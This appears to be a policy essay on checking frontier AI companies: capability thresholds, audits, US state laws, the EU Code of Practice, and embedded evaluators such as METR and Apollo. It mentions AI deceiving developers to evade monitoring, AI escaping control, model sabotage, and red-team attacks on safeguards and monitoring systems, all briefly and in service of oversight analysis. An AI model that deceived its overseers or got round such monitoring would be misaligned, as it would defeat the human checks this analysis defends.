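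A second test doesn't stop a company from running several tests and reporting the most convenient one. Medicine addressed this problem by requiring researchers to register trials in advance, and the advantage of sponsored drugs shrank afterwards. An AI company could likewise give an outside body a plan before testing, listing the tests, the number of attempts, the computing power for each and the score that would count as crossing the threshold. Anthropic gave up fixed tests in 2024 partly because its best tests kept changing, but under such a plan it could still add new tests if it also reported the results of the old ones.

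Test plans stop being useful once every new model gets a top score. The company should then assume that the model has crossed the threshold until it finds positive evidence otherwise. Without this rule, a company benefits from poor tests and has little reason to pay for better ones. OpenAI followed the rule with Astra, as Anthropic did with known biological weapons. But the rule is realistic only if the company can tolerate the consequences of a crossing. If every saturated test led to a pause of several years, companies would feel the pressure that Karnofsky described at Anthropic, and would probably lobby for laxer thresholds.

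### Safeguards need checking again and again

Adversarial testing, in which people try to break a protection, suits safeguards because a successful break is fairly easy to demonstrate. Experts can disagree about whether a model's help is significant, but a tester who gets a dangerous answer past a filter has shown the company a flaw it has to fix.

An auditor has to list everywhere the model runs and check each place to find gaps like the one on Anthropic's contractor platforms. That gap lasted eleven months, so a yearly inspection on a random day would have had about a 92 percent chance of falling within it, provided the inspection covered those platforms. The flaw that let contractors reach Mythos Preview without its filters lasted about two weeks. A yearly inspection would have had only a 4 percent chance of catching it, and monthly inspections would have raised that to nearly 50 percent.

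Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They therefore recommend combining periodic audits with automatic monitoring and extra reviews after major releases or incidents. They also want conclusions to lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

Incident reports and liability deal with failures that other checks don't prevent. Reports let other companies and the government learn from a failure that the company responsible might prefer to keep quiet. Liability makes the company pay for harm that would otherwise fall on other people, which should make it take more of that harm into account when it approves a safeguard. But liability can't do this fully for the worst cases. If a disaster cost $10 trillion and the company was worth $500 billion, its owners would bear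 at most a twentieth of the cost. Liability is also a poor check on thresholds, because a court would struggle to connect a death to the wording of a threshold chosen three years earlier.

### What an audit of a weak rule is worth

Suppose Heron's maker has chosen the lenient wording, under which a model crosses the threshold only if it enables a novice to complete the whole process of making a weapon. An honest, skilled auditor confirms that the company ran the trial it had promised, reads that nearly all the volunteers got stuck at one step, and agrees that Heron is below the threshold. The auditor certifies that the company followed its framework. Heron goes on sale without a special filter, and the certificate may reassure customers and legislators.

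The audit might even make things worse, because a company that expects to be audited has a reason to write rules it can easily keep. A company that promised to stop "any significant help" would risk a finding of non-compliance, while a competitor with a vaguer promise would pass.

Brundage and colleagues try to avoid this by having auditors judge a company against outside regulations and industry best practices as well as its own claims. They also want auditors to choose their own measures instead of only checking the ones the company selected. This would help most with safeguards, where the industry has some shared practices, and less with thresholds until somebody writes a standard to compare them with.

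### What the states require

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it approaches its thresholds, tests and safeguards, and then to follow it. The law sets no minimum standard for any of these, so much is left to the companies. It applies in full to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train.

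New York and Illinois copied most of this. According to *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, California and New York require identical frameworks. But the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a description "in detail", which California's law doesn't.

The legislatures decided part of the threshold themselves. All three laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. That is far below the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's framework. The laws also list the dangers that count, including help with weapons of mass destruction, AI that carries out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and AI that escapes its developer's control. A company therefore can't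 leave out any of these dangers, but it can still decide how capable a model must be before the danger counts as serious.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a yearly independent audit from 2028. Neither of the other states requires one (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026). In June 2025, though, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues) listed New York with Illinois among the states discussing bills with annual audits.

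| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Thresholds | Company sets them; must justify material changes within 30 days | Same | Same | Company sets them, but the Code lists dangers it must cover |
| Crossing | Company publishes a summary of its tests by launch | Same | Same, and an auditor checks compliance | Company reports to the AI Office, usually with outside evaluation |
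| Safeguards | Company must follow its own framework | Same | Same, with a yearly audit | Company must reduce the risk; the AI Office can order changes |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

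Under the 30-day rule for changes to a framework, a company can loosen a threshold, launch a model the next day, and wait four weeks to explain the change. Anthropic has usually given its reasons sooner, but the state laws don't require companies to.

The check on crossing determinations is also weak. Companies must disclose how far they involved outside evaluators, but it seems they can comply by saying they involved none. The laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and all three exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption is fair to people who make honest mistakes, but it means the ban covers an executive who knowingly omits a worrying result and not a scientist who has sincerely convinced himself that he can ignore it. Whistleblower protections could help expose the executive's omission, because they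 cover the employees responsible for assessing the most serious risks.

Illinois' auditor might do somewhat better. The audit covers the whole section of the law that contains the ban on misleading statements, so an auditor could question a reassuring account of a close result. The auditor also gets unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the law, and must assess the company's internal controls. But the auditor mainly decides whether the company has "substantially complied" with requirements it largely wrote for itself. The company then publishes a redacted audit report and sends that copy to the state. State officials who ask for the report are also legally entitled only to a redacted version.

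State reporting rules count stolen model weights as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury as a result, and the same condition applies to loss of control over a model. Anthropic's eleven months without filters probably would not have counted, because the company found no harm. Its model's intrusion into other organisations' systems probably would not have counted either. The rules do cover a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, even when nobody is hurt, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. That exception makes sense, and a filter that fails for months seems to deserve similar treatment.

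California's legislators weakened the bill before passing it. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, late changes cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and limited reporting of some incidents to those that cause harm. The remaining fines are small for companies of this size, so embarrassment and lawsuits under other laws may deter them more. None of the three laws creates a new right for victims to sue when a company violates its framework.

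*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends California's approach as a way to gather evidence before legislators commit to stricter rules. It argues that companies hold much of the relevant expertise and that acting too early could entrench policies that don't work. That is a good argument for starting with disclosure. But the paper also argues that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and better information about serious incidents. Without these, the state can't verify much.

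### What the European Union adds

The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including adversarially, and to assess and reduce what it calls systemic risks. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how companies can show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's duties. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

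That chapter takes one choice about thresholds away from the companies, because signatories must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework three months before the Code appeared. Each company still defines its own risk levels and decides which are acceptable, but it must justify them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

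The Code generally requires outside evaluators, as well as the company's own tests, when a company decides whether a model has crossed a risk threshold and whether its safeguards are adequate. A company can do without outside evaluators if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if it can't find anyone qualified. The first exception could matter a lot, because the company itself first judges whether a new model is similar enough to an old one. Theft of a model's weights counts as a serious incident under the Code even if nobody gets hurt, and the company has five days to report it.

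The AI Office has stronger powers than any of the three states. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a company to reduce a serious risk. The Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. A 3 percent fine would be about $2 billion for a company that earned as much all year as Anthropic did in its third quarter. These enforcement powers took effect only in August 2026, so there is little evidence of how willing officials are to use them against a popular product.

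### Anthropic's second framework

In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements. The framework is separate from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic described as voluntary and which can go beyond the law. The framework covers cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control, and includes tiers for judging models. Anthropic therefore assesses cyberattack under the framework, although the threshold table in the better-known Responsible Scaling Policy leaves it out.

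One good reason to keep a voluntary policy separate from the legally required framework is that a company that could be fined for missing any promise might stop making ambitious ones. But the separation also means that the thresholds people argue about may not have legal force. California's fines for breaking a framework and its 30-day rule on justifying changes apply to the framework a company publishes under the law. If Anthropic loosened only its voluntary policy, it probably wouldn't have to justify the change to the state, although the ban on misleading statements would still cover what it said about managing catastrophic risk. OpenAI similarly has a companion document alongside its *Preparedness Framework*. Anyone checking either company now has to compare two sets of promises to see where they differ.

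### Government testers

Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test some models before release. In 2024 they jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet for its abilities in biology, cyberattack and software development, and tried to get past its safeguards. They later tested OpenAI's o1 for the same three abilities.

Their work on safeguards has had more visible results. When the two teams examined ChatGPT agent in 2025, the American team found two previously unknown security flaws. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The British team sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse.

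Government testers are also well placed to check a company's decision about whether a model has crossed a threshold, because they can consult people with secret knowledge about weapons and don't depend on the company's fees. But companies gave them access voluntarily, and the agreements didn't let either institute block a launch. The institutes also gave the companies findings without ruling on whether a model had crossed a threshold. A company could read a troubling result, decide that the model's help was still not "significant", and release the model.

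### Amodei's proposal and the charge of capture

Anthropic's chief executive has asked for stricter law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlines federal legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the most advanced development. Under this proposal, the government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic is itself trying a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research.

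Most of the outline concerns judging whether a threshold has been crossed and approving safeguards, where mandatory outside testing would fill a gap in the state laws. The outline would affect thresholds less directly. A government that can block risky training has to judge for itself what is too risky, so officials would have to set some kind of threshold. The effect would depend largely on whether they wrote it themselves or borrowed the companies' wording.

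*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping regulation for its own benefit. In October, Sacks had objected more specifically to a draft safety bill that he said Anthropic had written. He said that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). The bill applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the level in the state laws.

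The charge of capture is more convincing for audits and embedded evaluators than for the other proposals. These checks cost a start-up a much larger share of its revenue than they cost Anthropic, and because computing power gets cheaper, more companies pass a fixed computing limit every year. Exempting companies below a minimum revenue, such as the states' $500 million, would solve most of this problem. Under the other proposals, Anthropic would be among the first companies to have its training blocked or its research delayed, and its business plan depends heavily on using AI to build better AI. It could still gain if the rules slowed its rivals more.

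The accusation does point to a conflict of interest. When a company drafts a bill, it helps set the thresholds for the whole industry, and its wording may favor its own models even if nobody intends that. Legislators should treat Amodei's outline like evidence from any other expert with a financial interest, and have somebody else write the thresholds.

### Can outsiders draw the line?

One objection is that governments are too slow. Amodei makes this point himself in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. No legislature could reword a threshold as often as Anthropic has.

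A regulator can set standards instead of a legislature, though. New York has given a new office in its financial regulator the power to make rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes, so some details can change without a new law. California's arrangement is slower, since a state department reviews the law's main definitions every year but can only recommend changes. Thresholds also shouldn't need to change as often as tests, because the amount of help that would make an amateur dangerous depends mostly on what amateurs find difficult, which doesn't change with every model. A body would probably be fast enough if it revised its thresholds once a year, let companies update their tests freely and had an emergency procedure for new dangers.

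Expertise is a harder problem, because the people who know most about these models tend to work for the companies or soon will. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on it, has joined OpenAI. A standard-setter would have to compete for the same people at government or charity salaries. But setting a threshold takes less inside knowledge than running a test. It requires people who understand weapons, epidemics and public risk, many of whom have never worked for an AI company. It also requires a choice about how many deaths are worth risking for the benefits of a product, and engineers have no special authority to make that choice for everyone else.

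Political pressure worries me mainly because of its record. In 1993, the US accounting standards board proposed that companies count executives' stock options as an expense. Companies objected fiercely, the Senate voted 88 to 9 against the proposal, and the board backed down. It imposed the rule only in 2004, after a series of accounting scandals. AI companies are richer and have more allies in government than most of the companies that won that fight, and the cuts to California's bill show that legislators already give way to such pressure.

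Secure funding and fixed terms for members would protect a standard-setter from some of this pressure, though it would still give way at times. But a company that sets its own thresholds also faces commercial pressure, usually in private. When the accounting board gave way, everyone could see what it had first proposed, who had objected and what it dropped, and its critics used that record to reopen the question ten years later.

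## How independent are the assessors that companies bring in?

The outside assessors now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI are more independent than the companies' own staff, but not fully so. The companies invited them, largely decide what they can see, and can keep at least some evidence out of their reports. Anthropic also pays one of them directly. Even so, some of them have published findings that were awkward for the company that invited them.

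### Four ways to influence an assessor

Suppose the maker of Heron, the imaginary biology model, brings in a testing firm to decide whether Heron has crossed the threshold. The maker can influence the firm's answer without asking anyone to lie.

Commercial conflicts can enter when a company chooses its assessor. In the earlier example, a test by one honest firm had a 34 percent chance of wrongly clearing Heron. If the company quietly hires four equally honest firms and publishes only the most favourable result, its chance of getting a clearance to publish rises to about 81 percent.

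Payment matters because a firm that wants next year's contract has a reason to give the company the benefit of the doubt. The company can also limit access. If it gives the firm three days with a version of Heron that refuses dangerous questions, the firm may truthfully report that it found little. A company that controls publication can also block the report, or publish its conclusion without the results that would make readers doubt it.

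An assessor can be free of one of these influences but subject to another. For example, a charity that accepts no fees still needs the company's permission to carry out its assessment.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experiment on fixing this kind of conflict took place at factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year to measure pollution. The rules looked strict: audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose the right to work.

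Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that these rules had largely failed. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. For most plants, this was less than the cost of taking the readings properly, so some auditors were presumably making the numbers up.

Working with the state regulator, the researchers ran a two-year experiment on all 473 plants subject to these audits in two industrial regions. Half the plants, chosen at random, carried on as before. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of the other plants and paid the auditor a flat fee from a central fund, enough to cover the cost of the measurements and a modest profit. A separate technical agency then made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. An auditor who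 invented readings at ten plants would have had about an 89 percent chance of a repeat visit to at least one of them. At the start of the second year, the researchers also told these auditors that their pay would depend on their accuracy, as measured by the repeat visits.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often only just within it. The new system cut these false reports by 80 percent, to roughly 6 percent of audits. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

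Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest drop that came mostly from the dirtiest plants. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an accurate report.

This is encouraging for anyone designing AI audits, but it doesn't show which part of the arrangement to copy. The researchers introduced all the changes together, so the experiment couldn't separate their effects, although other evidence suggested that paying for accuracy helped by itself. Moving the payments to a central fund might achieve much less without the repeat visits.

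Pollution is also easier to check than the danger of an AI model. A second team can put an instrument in the same chimney, but no instrument measures whether a model's help is "significant". An auditor who invents a reading also knows it is false. Bazerman had argued that auditors who are close to their clients can't be impartial however hard they try. The auditors in Gujarat changed their behaviour when their incentives changed, which counts against the strongest version of that claim. But the experiment is weaker evidence about assessors who sincerely misjudge an unclear case.

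Credit ratings depend more on judgement. A company that issues bonds usually pays an agency to rate how likely it is to repay them. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia, who compared the ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the issuer and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. In 2008, New York's attorney general got the agencies to agree to charge for ratings upfront, which makes an agency's fee depend less on whether the client likes the result.

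### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun to receive this access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six members, and Anthropic gave them company equipment and office space.

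Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. This is an improvement on some of METR's earlier arrangements with AI companies, which required it to submit certain evaluation reports for their review and approval, so a company could have blocked the publication of an unwelcome one.

METR also took no payment from Anthropic for its November assessment. It can afford to refuse because it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. But AI companies give METR access to their models and free tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. METR could probably replace the tokens with donated money, but only Anthropic can give it access to Anthropic's models.

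Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. As evidence of this closeness, Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

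Gyges is right that embedded evaluators lack the authority of bank supervisors. Amodei compared the two, but bank supervisors work for the government, and a bank can't make them leave. The argument about social ties is weaker as a prediction of what METR will do. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and reported several new vulnerabilities, and in November METR publicly disagreed with how Anthropic had presented a close call. People who were only protecting their friends probably wouldn't have published either one.

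Still, published criticism can't show how much criticism an assessor held back. METR has been unusually frank about this.

### What METR gave up in the spring

For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR ran a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. The companies shared their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and had no right to approve the public report. But each company could leave the exercise silently, for any reason, until it had approved the private information that METR could publish about it.

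Companies could leave the assessment without public disclosure, which makes the list of participants hard to interpret. Four companies appear in the report, and readers can't tell whether a fifth started and then left after seeing where the assessment was heading. If companies with worse results are more likely to leave, the ones that remain will make the industry look safer than it is. METR presumably accepted this because some companies might not have joined otherwise, and a report on four companies is better than none.

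METR also acknowledged that its need for good relationships with the companies had affected smaller decisions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main conclusions. Each omission is reasonable, since a careful assessor shouldn't publish weak claims. But an assessor that depends on a company's goodwill may hold unflattering claims to a stricter standard than flattering ones.

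METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing suggests they were wrong. But its admission is good evidence that dependence on access can influence an assessor much as a fee can.

### Redaction without a veto

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's two November reports. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR did both, and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

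In October 2025, METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, compared the full and public versions, and found the redactions justified on the whole. By November 2026, Anthropic was removing most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, but readers had much less evidence to check them against.

When an assessor publishes a conclusion without the evidence, its value depends on how reliable the assessor is. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that Heron is dangerous, and an assessor then clears it. If assessors of this kind clear 90 percent of harmless models and 10 percent of dangerous ones, the reader should lower the estimate to about 3 percent. If commercial pressure leads them to clear half of all dangerous models, the estimate should fall only to about 12 percent. The published conclusion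 would be the same in both cases, so readers need the evidence, or some record of the assessor's past accuracy, to tell which kind of assessor they are dealing with.

### The Accenture partnership

Accenture, a large consulting firm, has closer commercial ties to Anthropic than METR does. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) says that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work of trying to break Anthropic's models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations.

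Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The two companies were already business partners by December 2025, when Anthropic (2025) announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude and that the companies would form a joint business group to help large organisations adopt it.

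Accenture therefore earns money by helping its clients use the product it will evaluate. If its evaluators found a serious flaw in Claude's safeguards, their colleagues might have to explain to those clients why they had recommended Claude. US law restricts which other services financial auditors can sell to the companies they audit, partly to prevent this kind of conflict.

Accenture looks like an odd choice by Anthropic's own criteria for independence. In October, Anthropic wrote that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture as a whole has thousands of other clients and would survive losing Anthropic, but a team whose whole job is evaluating Anthropic, or a business group built around Claude, would be much less likely to.

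Accenture does have some advantages over a small charity like METR. It knows how large organisations use AI, and it can hire far more people. It might also find it easier to give up the work, because if Anthropic cut off its access, it would lose only one contract among many. The conflict would matter least in work with a clear right answer, such as finding requests that get past a filter, and most in judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

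Anthropic has acknowledged that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. According to Stanciuc, it also said that pooled or government funding would be better than paying evaluators directly.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. On 12 September 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, matched Amodei's pledge to give embedded evaluators employee-level access. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers; Goodfire, a company that analyses models' internal workings; and Transluce, a research non-profit.

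In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI gives the assessors "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. An employee who suspects a problem can often look into it or ask around, while an assessor whose access depends on an agreed topic may need the company's permission to do the same.

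METR, for example, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It has a lot of freedom within that run and can set its own priorities, examine the model at different stages and design its own experiments. The largest run is a sensible place to start, but if the worst behaviour occurred in a smaller run, METR wouldn't find it.

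Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot request them merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

Under a separate rule, Apollo can't publish what OpenAI's staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This would apply, for example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been off for a month. It is fair to protect OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but the rule also lets OpenAI decide whether to confirm facts that employees know and documents may not record. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can at least disclose the refusal.

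Goodfire's work is closer to consulting, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The prospect of being bought could make an assessor eager to please the buyer, but turning down that much money suggests Goodfire values its independence.

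| Arrangement | What the assessors see | What the company can keep out | What the assessors can reveal about omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR with four companies, spring 2026 | Top internal models and selected private information | Any private information about itself, or its whole participation | Redactions, but not silent exits |
| METR at Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Access like an employee's | Any private information | That Anthropic redacted material, and whether it mattered |
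| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Selected models, training data and records | Confidential evidence, and staff statements that nobody has confirmed | The effect of redactions, and refusals to confirm |

OpenAI presented its agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz thinks this is plausible, because the accord asks for less than Altman promised. He hopes the pilot will lead to the fuller access Altman described. The promise is only a few months old, so it is too early to call it broken.

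The new assessors also check only some of the companies' decisions. OpenAI's initial assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, and METR's November work at Anthropic examined whether the company had crossed one threshold. None of these projects gives outsiders a say in how the companies word their thresholds.

### How much assurance an audit can give

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish audits that may reach the same conclusion but deserve very different amounts of trust. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and rely substantially on what the company gives them. At the second, they see more private information, examine the organisation as well as its models, and take less on trust. The higher levels move towards continuous checking, and an audit at the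 highest level should hold up even if the company actively tries to deceive the auditors. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them.

An auditor at the lowest level might take a list from Heron's maker of everywhere the model runs and check the filter in each place. An auditor at a higher level would look for places missing from the list, for example by comparing it with records of the maker's computing use. The second audit is much more likely to find something like the contractor platforms that Anthropic itself had overlooked.

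METR's autumn work at Anthropic probably comes closest to the second level, and it is well short of the highest. In its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR acknowledged that its practices at the time wouldn't withstand a developer that tried to game them. That may be acceptable while companies volunteer for these reviews and mostly want to know the answer, but it would be a serious weakness if a launch worth billions of dollars depended on the result.

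A high level of assurance doesn't remove the conflict of interest that arises when a company pays its auditor. An auditor who sees everything may still interpret an unclear result generously in the hope of another contract.

### The case for secrecy

Anthropic gives two reasons for showing evidence to evaluators instead of publishing it. Some information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. The first reason is very strong for information such as a working method of getting past a biology filter or a list of the steps at which a model helps most with a weapon. A competent assessor can read those details on the public's behalf.

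The commercial argument for secrecy is weaker for measurements of how fast models are improving than for training methods, because such measurements soon go out of date. In November, OpenAI published a record of how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, had changed over time. This shows that a leading developer can release informative data about its progress when it wants to, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic could safely publish its equivalent.

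Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues more broadly against relying on private assessments. Auditing works when people already agree on what to check. An accountant can verify a company's profit from confidential records because there are rules for calculating profit. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and Cotra worries that people are talking about "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. If the evidence stays private, other researchers can't find errors in it or use it to develop better methods.

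Cotra works for METR, so she has little obvious reason to understate what private assessors can do, though she was writing for herself. Her argument is strongest for AI research and loss of control, where experts disagree about how to interpret the evidence, and weaker for biological weapons, where publishing the evidence could cause harm. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, similarly said that access isn't enough without expertise and tests that others can repeat. Hugging Face is in early talks to evaluate Anthropic.

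Companies could keep most of their legitimate secrets and still give up some control over redactions. They could let a second assessor read the unredacted report and state whether the evidence supports its conclusions. They could agree to publish redacted material after a year unless it would still be dangerous. Or they could let an outside referee settle disputes over redactions, much as a judge can read a trade secret privately before deciding whether to keep it out of the public record. A referee would help most with evidence that is both commercially useful and embarrassing, because the company can't credibly judge its own motives for hiding it.

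### What pooled or public money would change

Under a pooled system, every large developer would pay into a common fund, and an independent body would choose assessors and pay them from it. The developers could easily afford this. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of revenue, a levy of 0.1% would raise about $67 million a year from that company alone, nearly as much as the commitments METR raised in six months.

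The body could copy much of the Gujarat design by drawing an assessor at random from a qualified list, paying a flat fee, and having a second team retest one model in five. Repeat tests would be useful for AI even without a measuring instrument. If the second team gets a much higher score from the same model under the same conditions, the first team probably didn't draw out the model's full ability. The body could then pay assessors partly for finding abilities that others had missed.

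Retesting wouldn't settle every question. Two teams could get identical scores and still disagree about whether the model's help was significant, and nobody can rerun a company's past year to see how fast it would have progressed without AI. Random assignment would achieve little at first, because few groups have the necessary skills. If only three can do the work and all of them hope to keep good relations with the same few companies, choosing one at random won't make the assessor much more independent.

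Government funding would end assessors' financial dependence on the companies but expose them to political pressure. A minister who wanted a national champion to succeed could cut the budget of an office that kept finding problems. A levy set in law and paid automatically would be harder to cut than a yearly grant.

Neither kind of funding would give assessors access. METR already takes no money from Anthropic, yet Anthropic still controls its access and what it can publish. To change that, assessors would need a right to access and report that came from a law, or from a contract the company couldn't end after an unwelcome finding.
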